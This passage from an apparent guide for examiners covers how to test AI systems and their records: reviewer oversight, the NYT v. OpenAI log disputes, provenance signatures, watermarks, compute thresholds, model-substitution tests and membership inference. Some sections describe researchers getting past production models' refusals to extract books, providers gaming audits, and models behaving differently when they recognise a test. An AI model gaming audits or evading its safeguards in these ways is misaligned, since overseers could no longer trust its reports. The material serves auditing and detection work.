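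Suppose that a company's reviewers accepted 4,960 of 5,000 recommendations, at a median of six seconds each. The agreement rate is 99.2%, which looks like rubber-stamping. But if the system was right 99.2% of the time, perfect reviewers would have produced exactly the same figure. The log shows only the total number of overrides, which depends on how often the system errs as well as on how often reviewers notice. The two invented offices below would have the same log:

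| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Weaker system, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 250 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers overrode | 40 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers overrode | 0 | 25 |
| Total overrides in the log | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that got through | 0 | 235 |

The time spent on each review is better evidence. A median of six seconds means at least half the reviews took six seconds or less. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 24 words in that time, which is not enough for a CV. There may still be an innocent explanation. For example, reviewers may have read the files in another program and opened this one only to record their decisions. The examiner should ask to watch a few reviews before drawing a conclusion.

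The tester then plants 50 errors, and the reviewers catch three, or 6%. With a sample of 50, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 17%. This result distinguishes between the two offices in the table because the tester knows which recommendations are wrong and no longer has to guess how accurate the system is. If the system makes 250 errors in 5,000 cases, reviewers who catch 6% of them miss 235.

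Airport security services use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. For the test to work, the reviewers must not know which cases are planted. The files should belong to invented people, or the tester should intercept the decisions before they affect anyone. The planted errors should include both good candidates rejected and bad ones accepted, since a reviewer might check only the rejections.

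The errors must also be ones that a careful person would notice. The examiner can check this by giving the same 50 files to experienced staff, with plenty of time and without the system's recommendations. If they get 45 right, the reviewers' score of three is strong evidence that the reviewers did not check carefully, but if they get only five right, the test mostly shows that the cases were hard. The company should not choose the errors, because it could plant obvious ones, such as a surgeon with no medical degree, and report an excellent score.

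The test measures how reviewers work now, so the examiner also needs to know whether the staff, workload or software has changed since the disputed decision. Reviewers who have heard about the test will probably be more careful for a few weeks. A good score also doesn't prove that reviewers had the authority to overrule the system, so the examiner needs to check whether their earlier overrides stood. No European court has fixed a catch rate below which a decision becomes "solely automated", but reviewers who miss 47 of 50 catchable errors could hardly be described as making the decisions.

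### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A company may also resist handing over logs because they contain other people's secrets. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, and part of the dispute is about who is responsible when ChatGPT reproduces one. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspaper manipulated its prompts to force this result, and that people do not normally use ChatGPT that way. Logs of ordinary conversations, which OpenAI holds, are the best evidence of how people normally use ChatGPT.

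The publishers asked in May 2024 for logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it stored old conversations in compressed form and would have to unpack billions of them to search the text, so the parties would need a sample. According to OpenAI (2025), in its objection to the later orders, the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then sought 120 million, and finally accepted its offer of 20 million. OpenAI gave them a list with details such as dates but no text, and they chose nearly 20 million conversations from it. OpenAI then began to unpack these and "de-identify" them by removing names, contact details and similar information.

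The parties then disagreed about who should search the sample. OpenAI wanted to find the relevant conversations using search terms and text matching, and hand over only those. By the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI also pointed out that de-identified conversations can still contain private information, such as a user's account of her finances or immigration status.

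Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the whole sample, and she confirmed the order in December. She reasoned that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and the others to OpenAI's defence. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her rulings in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He took users' privacy seriously but thought the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order limiting access to the logs protected it adequately.

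The judges were probably right. If OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would have had to trust its choice of search terms. They also needed to see the conversations without copying to work out how common copying was. The sample had to be large because copying is rare. At a rate of one in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 conversations would most likely contain no examples. Millions of users lost some privacy without having a say, although inspecting the logs on OpenAI's premises might have reduced that loss.

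In December, OpenAI delivered the sample the court had ordered, but an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions in it, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in late January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. Later logs would understate how much of that text the model had given users before the filter.

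### Gaps and deletions

A sample of any size can mislead if the missing records differ from the ones that remain. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase. Judge Stein let the order stand, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended by agreement that September, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

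In an invented example, suppose that 5% of a sample of 20 million conversations are ones that users deleted, and that copying occurs in one in 100,000 of the kept conversations but ten in 100,000 of the deleted ones. The full sample then contains 290 cases of copying. If the company replaces the deleted conversations with kept ones, the sample contains only 200, so losing 5% of the records hides almost a third of the cases.

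In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order. They say it replaced about a tenth of the sample the plaintiffs had chosen, partly because of deletions and partly because of what it called a processing error, and that the replacements included too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web. They also allege that OpenAI already had a de-identified set of 78 million conversations while it was telling the court how burdensome it would be to prepare 20 million. By their account, OpenAI later replied that this set had been open to inspection since April 2025.

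These are the publishers' claims. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the *Times* of deleting records of its own use of OpenAI's models.

Many gaps in logs have ordinary causes, such as a privacy promise or the cost of storage. An examiner should be more suspicious if the company changed its deletion schedule after the dispute began, if it kept the records that help it and lost others of the same age, or if it can search its logs for its own purposes but not for the court's. The examiner should ask for the written deletion policy and a weekly count of records. A sudden drop shows where to look, even if nobody can recover the text. Whether the gap should count against the company is a separate legal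 question, which may depend on whether the company meant to destroy evidence.

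## Checking records of data, training and origin

The examiner needs a provenance record to establish which books a developer trained an AI system on, how much computing the training took, or whether a picture found online came from an image generator. Ideally, someone hashed and signed that record at the time. Chat logs and crash recorders don't cover these facts because they show only what a system did once people were using it.

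### How to make and check a record

Take a developer that buys a collection of news articles, removes the duplicates and trains a model on the rest. To record the removal of duplicates, its software would:

1. hash the collection before and after the step
2. write an entry with both hashes, the time, and the program and settings it used
3. link the entry to the previous one, by including the hash of the entry for the purchase
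4. sign the whole entry with the developer's secret key.

The entry for the training run links back to this one in the same way and includes the hash of the finished weights.

The examiner starts at the end of the chain. She hashes the weights she received, compares the result with the training entry and verifies the signature. She must also confirm that the key belongs to the developer, usually from a certificate, which is a statement signed by an organisation she already trusts. Then she checks that the dataset used in training has the same hash as the one produced by the previous step, and repeats this check for each earlier step back to the purchase. If two hashes differ, somebody changed the data or left out a step.

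As with a signed log, a valid signature shows who made the record and that it has not changed since, but it does not show that the record was true or complete. If an employee labels a folder of pirated books "licensed", every hash and signature will still match.

### Content credentials and watermarks

For pictures, sound and video, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reduces the check to confirming that the credential's hash matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted issuer. A screenshot doesn't carry the credential, and a social media site may remove it when compressing an upload.

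A watermark can survive some of this because it is a hidden pattern in the content itself. One common method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in two before each word, then makes the model more likely to choose a word from the favoured half. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured halves. If watermarked text takes 70%, a passage of 200 words should contain about 140 of them, and ordinary text would reach that number less than once in ten million passages. In a passage of 20 words, 70% is only 14 words, which ordinary text reaches about 6% of the time, so watermarks are of little use in short answers.

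The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

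The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of July. Under the code, signatories normally use both digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark. A watermark is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and very short text needs no mark. The code names no metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, says only C2PA meets its criteria.

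Signatories must also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge. On request, the tool must supply a signed result containing the hash of the submitted file and the time of the test. In court, the other side can then confirm that the result belongs to the disputed file. Providers may restrict the detection of text watermarks to verified experts, including regulators and researchers, because the results are less reliable.

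The compulsory mark records only that AI generated or altered the content. Adding the name of the system, the time or the model version is optional, and the code imposes no general duty to keep prompts. A mark on Jason Allen's picture would have shown the Copyright Office that he had used AI, but not how much of the picture he controlled.

A missing mark proves even less. Southern (2026) explains in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that text without a watermark may still be AI-generated. It may come from an older model, for example. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises marks from day one on models launched in the EU since 2 August, but describes the work on earlier models as still in progress. People can also remove marks. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that cut the detection rate of three leading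 kinds of image watermark below 50%.

Detectors also flag works that have no watermark. Suppose the Copyright Office ran a detector on half a million applications a year, 1% of which contained a watermark. If the detector flagged 99% of the marked works and 1% of the unmarked ones, it would flag 4,950 applications correctly and 4,950 wrongly. The provider can tune a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more marked works. An examiner should treat a flag as a reason to question the applicant, and should ask for the detector's error rates before relying on it any further.

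### Signed records of training

Software companies list the components of their products in a "bill of materials". The practice spread because the US government began to require such lists from its suppliers (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*). An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, any earlier model the developer built on, and the training settings.

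*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer should record for each training run: the data, the code, the surrounding software, the settings, the type of chip, and the run's times and logs. The developer signs this record together with the resulting model's hash, so nobody can pass it off as another model's. Before a company uses a model, an automatic gate checks the evidence and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model, and the gate holds it back until someone supplies the missing evidence or repackages the model safely.

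Quarantine is a sensible idea for examiners too, because a missing record leaves a claim unproved but doesn't show that it is false. The paper is a proposal, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how much delay the gate would cause or how many harmless models it would hold up. Their scheme also lets the developer sign its own claims, which is still self-attestation, although the developer can't quietly revise them later.

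*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training service that acts as a neutral observer and keeps the training record instead of the customer. The customer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings but can't run any code of their own. The service trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both a record of the process and the bill of materials. Anyone with the service's public key can then check the signatures, or upload a file and compare its hash with the recorded one.

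The researchers tested the service on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, which added about 3% to the shortest training job (13 seconds) and 0.2% to the longest (231 seconds).

These were tiny jobs, but hashing would be practical for a large model too. Forty trillion tokens (the word fragments that text models process) take up about 160 terabytes. A processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would take 44 hours, and a hundred of them would take less than half an hour.

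The larger drawback is that the prototype runs only a few preset kinds of training job, because a customer who could run their own code might falsify the record. Leading developers constantly rewrite their training code, so they could hardly use such a service as it stands. The researchers suggest that secure hardware could eventually allow more flexibility. The service also checks only the format of the data, so it rejects malformed files but would accept a deliberately corrupted dataset or a pirated book in the right format.

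### Four ways a record can fail

A false entry at the start of the chain is hard to find because every later check will pass. The examiner has to compare the entry with something outside the chain. If the record lists a folder as licensed, she can ask the supposed seller for the invoice, or pick a hundred documents at random and trace each one to its source.

Omitting a dataset is easier than lying about one. A developer could sign accurate records for forty datasets and never mention the forty-first. Token counts may reveal the omission. If the recorded datasets contain 36 trillion tokens, the developer says it used each one once, and the training log shows 40 trillion tokens processed, then 4 trillion are unaccounted for. The log could also be false, so the examiner should compare it with the cluster's usage records. Tests of the finished model may also suggest that it learned from data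 missing from the list. The examiner should also ask for the records of any earlier model the developer started from, since the missing dataset may have been used to train that model.

When someone strips a credential from a picture, an examiner will notice only if she has a reason to expect one. A watermark may have survived, or an earlier copy online may still have its credential. She should be careful with replacements, because a person who removes one credential can sometimes attach another under their own name. The new signature would be valid but would show only who signed the file most recently.

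Someone who steals a signing key can produce signatures that pass every mathematical check. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva rank this in the most serious of their five threat levels and assume that an attacker could do it for under $50,000. Such a theft would be especially damaging to a service like AIBoMGen, whose prototype signs everything with one key. An investigator might still detect the forgery by finding that the service has no trace of the training job the record describes.

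Once the owner discovers that its signing key was stolen, it can revoke the certificate, but the examiner still has to separate the genuine signatures from the forged ones. A time stamp from an independent service helps if it shows that the signed record existed before the theft. The examiner can't rely on the date inside the record, because the thief can write any date.

### What public summaries of training data leave out

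Current law requires much less than a signed record. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. Under the template, providers must name large public datasets, but for text collected from the web, they generally need to list only the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted, licensed or personal material.

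A songwriter with a small website will probably learn nothing definite from either. Her site is unlikely to be in the top 10%, and a statement that the data "includes copyrighted text from the public web" could apply to almost anyone. She also can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

Henry, in *The Article 10 verification gap*, proposes that providers of high-risk systems sign a Merkle root, a single fingerprint of their whole training dataset. Software hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. A billion documents need about 30 rounds. To prove that a document is in the set, the provider reveals it along with about 30 hashes, and the examiner recomputes the root without seeing any other document.

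Henry founded a company that promotes this technology, and he overstates the case for it. He writes that authorities have no independent technical means to check a single claim about a dataset, but the AI Act lets them demand access to the training data of high-risk systems. He also promises a check that takes less than a second and doesn't require the raw data, but it would confirm only that the provider had signed the fingerprint.

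The fingerprint is useful when a court later orders the developer to hand over the dataset. If the developer has since deleted the pirated books, the dataset's root will no longer match the recorded one. The songwriter still can't settle her question with hashes alone, because they would miss a slightly altered copy of her lyric. An expert would have to search the text itself for close matches.

### Compute thresholds and the 10²⁶ line

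Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, a quantity known as training compute. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Lawmakers use compute as a rough proxy for capability because it can be calculated before anyone tests the model. But the developer does the calculation itself, and the inputs are usually secret.

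The common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. When the model processes a token, it uses each weight in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per weight, making six in total. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

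Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold. Training it on 45 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. A developer who left one dataset of 5 trillion tokens out of the record could therefore make the larger training run appear to fall below the threshold.

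Honest people can also arrive at different totals. Text that the model reads twice counts twice. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic for long documents. It also needs a separate addition for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Anyone checking a figure near the threshold needs to know what the developer included.

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures of this kind. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If so, SB 53 did not require a risk report before Anthropic released those models, though they may still have reached the EU's lower compute threshold.

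A discussion on the forum LessWrong shows how little information outsiders had. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that he had guessed 650 billion active parameters for one family of Claude models and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations by the formula. After Anthropic's statement, he lowered his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. He also changed his assumption about how efficiently the chips run, to keep the new guess consistent with Anthropic's prices. He pointed out that, since the wording was "most", the largest models could still be above the line.

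Anthropic's statement is self-attestation, but it only partly serves the company's interests. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish thinks could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. But the figures also make Anthropic look unusually efficient, which customers and investors may like. The statement is probably true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it from what Anthropic has published.

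An outsider would need several records to confirm such a figure for one model. The weights and configuration file give the number of active parameters. The training log gives the number of tokens, which should agree with the signed dataset records and the number of training passes over each dataset. The developer should supply the same records for reinforcement learning and for any earlier model this one was built on.

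The outsider should then calculate the total a second way, using the number of chips and how long they ran. The cluster's scheduling records show both, and cloud invoices or electricity bills can support them. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of capacity for 111 days, perform about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 45% of capacity, they would perform 1.08 × 10²⁶. The outsider could use this calculation to catch a developer who had reported a tenth of the true figure, but would also need good measurements of the percentage of capacity used to decide a case this close to the threshold.

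Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip type, chip-hours, model, data and user for every computing job. The logs are meant to show how a company divides its computing between research and other work. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If the same error applied to a single training run, a run reported at 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations could have used as many as 1.02 × 10²⁶.

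Someone independent would also have to see the log. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could compare the training logs with the chip records.

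## Testing the model from outside

Training records may be false or incomplete, and some developers keep few of them. An examiner can still send queries to the finished model and study its answers. This black-box testing works best for claims about what a model can do, such as recite a novel. It gives much weaker evidence of what the developer trained the model on, or of what the model will never do.

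### Setting up a fair test

Suppose a novelist says that a chatbot can reproduce her book. The examiner, or an expert working for the court, should take these steps in order:

1. Confirm which model is answering, because a service can send requests to a different model from the one it names.
2. Fix the version, switch web search off and write down the settings.
3. Choose the inputs before seeing any results. The expert might pick 100 passages at random and decide how many words must match. An expert who keeps trying passages until one works, and reports only that one, hides the failures.
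4. Run each input several times, because the answers vary.
5. Run the same test on a control, such as a similar novel that came out after the developer had trained the model. If the control "matches" too, the threshold is too low.
6. Report every attempt and the margin of error. If 12 of the 100 passages match, the true share for the whole book is probably between 7% and 20%.

### Is the right model answering?

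A company that resells access to a model can save money by using a cheaper model to answer some requests. Asking the chatbot its name doesn't help detect this, since the operator can instruct it to give any name.

An expert who has a trusted copy of the model can use a statistical test to help check whether the service is running the same one. She sends the same prompts to the service and to the copy, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Randomness alone causes some difference. To estimate how much, she pools all the answers and splits them at random into two groups, thousands of times, measuring the difference each time. If the random groups hardly ever differ as much as the original two sets, the service is probably not running the same model in the same way.

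*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a test of this type to 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights. A provider may have compressed the weights to save memory or trained the model further, so a difference doesn't prove fraud.

Some unofficial resellers seem to sell a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that researchers had used for 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service, while the resellers' versions got about 37%. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks support a finding of substitution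 but don't prove it, and that a pass covers only the period of the test.

Substitution is harder to detect if the provider swaps only some of the answers. The 2025 paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that swapping 20% of them was enough to make Gao's test no better than chance. Honest providers also differ from one another because they choose different settings and add hidden instructions.

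*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish model substitution from an honest change of settings. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that still look odd. Across 26 services that appeared honest, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the company's main comparison, two older tests never detected the substitution after the company adjusted them to tolerate honest variation. *API-TAIL* also missed it every time in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

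The method requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using the limits of each model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions the researchers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, although that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

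Neither comparison helps if the developer is under suspicion and the official service is the only reference. The expert then needs a copy of the weights whose hash matches one the developer recorded earlier.

### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

Getting a long passage out of a model is the strongest black-box evidence of memorisation, and Getty lacked it in London. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

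They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the model must get 50 tokens in a row right. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would do so only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

The researchers used two controls to check that lucky guesses did not pass the threshold. They tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced only widely copied text such as Bible verses. They also tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained, and the models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from them.

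The results varied between books. About 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta. The results also varied between models of similar size. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B about 6%.

A model's average rate of memorisation is a poor guide to how much of any one book it has memorised. Only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of books were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the same model had memorised essentially all of *1984*. A developer's truthful statement that its model memorises very little therefore doesn't rebut a claim by the copyright owner of a book it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation between books also makes class actions a poor fit for claims about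 memorisation, because proof that a model memorised one author's book is little evidence that it memorised another's.

How much can be extracted also depends on how much of the book the prompt includes. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt included 800 tokens of the book instead of 50. But Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from only its first few words.

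Commercial services add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four such services in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of each book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Two models complied at once. For the other two, the researchers had to vary the request until one version got past the safeguards. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

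| Model | Attempts needed to get past the safeguards | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The table shows each model's best run, with settings tuned to that model, so it is not a ranking. Even 4% of this novel is about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had trained all four models, and could not get even its opening from any of them.

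GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the text is missing from the weights.

In Munich, the number of attempts could decide who is liable, because a developer could more easily argue that a user "provoked" an output after 5,179 attempts than after a simple request. Developers have since released newer models, so a claimant would have to repeat the experiment on the version in dispute.

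### Was this text in the training data?

A developer may have trained a model on a text even if nobody can get the model to reproduce it. Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that models can respond differently to examples they trained on. The usual sign in a language model is that it assigns the text a higher probability. But a model also assigns a high probability to a press release full of stock phrases, whether or not the release was in its training data.

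To show by testing a model that it was trained on a particular text, an expert has to know how the model would have responded to that text if the developer had left it out of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody can find this out for a large commercial model, because it would mean training the model again. Without this knowledge, the expert can't tell the court how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer had used a text.

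Comparing the text with newer ones that can't have been in the model's training data doesn't solve the problem. The model may predict the newer texts less accurately only because they mention newer people and events.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) shows how hard such results are to interpret. It tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised passages from books by the technical publisher O'Reilly, and compared books published before and after the model's training cut-off. The test's score for telling the two groups apart was 0.82 on paywalled pages and 0.64 on free ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores could be above 0.5 because the newer books cover newer software, but that doesn't explain the gap between the scores as easily. The gap is a reason to ask OpenAI where it got the books, though with only 24 books tested, it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was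 trained on paywalled ones.

In October 2026 a controlled experiment avoided most of these difficulties. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes its data and methods. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The developer's original model showed how the model would have behaved without the added documents, which is a better comparison than any real claimant would have.

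Even so, the test rarely identified individual documents from the training data. When the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, it detected only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. At those rates, if 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag 998 others.

The test did much better with collections of documents, because small effects add up. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The researchers needed 87 pairs when they used the published model from just before this training stage as the comparison. The test also did better with repeated documents, catching 79% of those the model had been trained on eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

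In the same experiment, adding many similar papers to the training data also made scientific papers that the model had never seen more predictable to it. This effect was nearly twice that of adding a paper itself. A newspaper that compares its articles with unrelated texts may therefore prove only that the model trained on some other newspaper.

A developer can also weaken the evidence on purpose by training on paraphrased texts. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* and found that membership tests on the original texts worked much less well. They conclude that the method isn't enough on its own in a copyright dispute. They also note that the court that ruled on Anthropic's training relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

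Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model trained on a text: extraction, a watermark that the owner adds to the text before publishing it, and a random marker. Suppose a newspaper puts a random nine-digit number in each article. If the model never trained on an article, its number is no more likely to rank highly than any other of the billion possible numbers, so the chance that the model ranks it among the 1,000 most probable is one in a million. The newspaper has to add the markers before anyone collects the articles, so they can't help a songwriter whose lyrics have been online for years.

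### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 customer queries at random, runs them and finds no copied lyrics. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. If the service answers 10 million queries a day, it could still be producing up to about 10,000 violations a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need to run about 30 million queries without finding a violation.

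The limit holds only for queries like those in the sample, so the mix of customers matters. If the 3,000 queries were spread evenly over ten languages, each language had only 300, and the limit for each is about 1%. If the customers in the sample were mostly accountants, the test is weak evidence of how the model responds to teenagers who want song lyrics.

It is even weaker evidence about people who are trying to get round the safeguards. Someone who gave up on GPT-4.1 after 5,000 failed attempts could have correctly reported a success rate below 0.06%, since one success in 5,179 attempts is about 0.02%. But a persistent user still got the first chapter. An expert should therefore report the results of random sampling and deliberate attacks separately.

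### When the tested system is not the one in use

An accurate test can still mislead if the system behaves differently for customers. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress's research service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted putting the software in nearly half a million cars. According to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015), the EPA then told all carmakers that it would add checks designed to find such software.

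An AI provider could do the same more easily, because it receives every test query and sends back every answer. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a provider would have to cheat to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and compares the approval rates. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a lender whose gap is one point over the limit needs to change only two answers. If the auditor knew the true answers to 20 of the 400 beforehand, she would have less than a 10% chance of catching either change.

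The same paper recounts a Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters found that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The site then looked better in the regulators' searches than it did to its users.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody at the company intends it.

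*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the company's audit interface can't detect answers that the company has altered consistently. Sending more queries through that interface won't help. The auditor needs a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and its public site.

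The second source doesn't have to match the first perfectly. In a simulated audit, the researchers had to guess people's gender from their names, and about 94% of their guesses were right. With 127 cross-checks, they still had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. But the auditor must measure the error rate independently, because a company that supplies it can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

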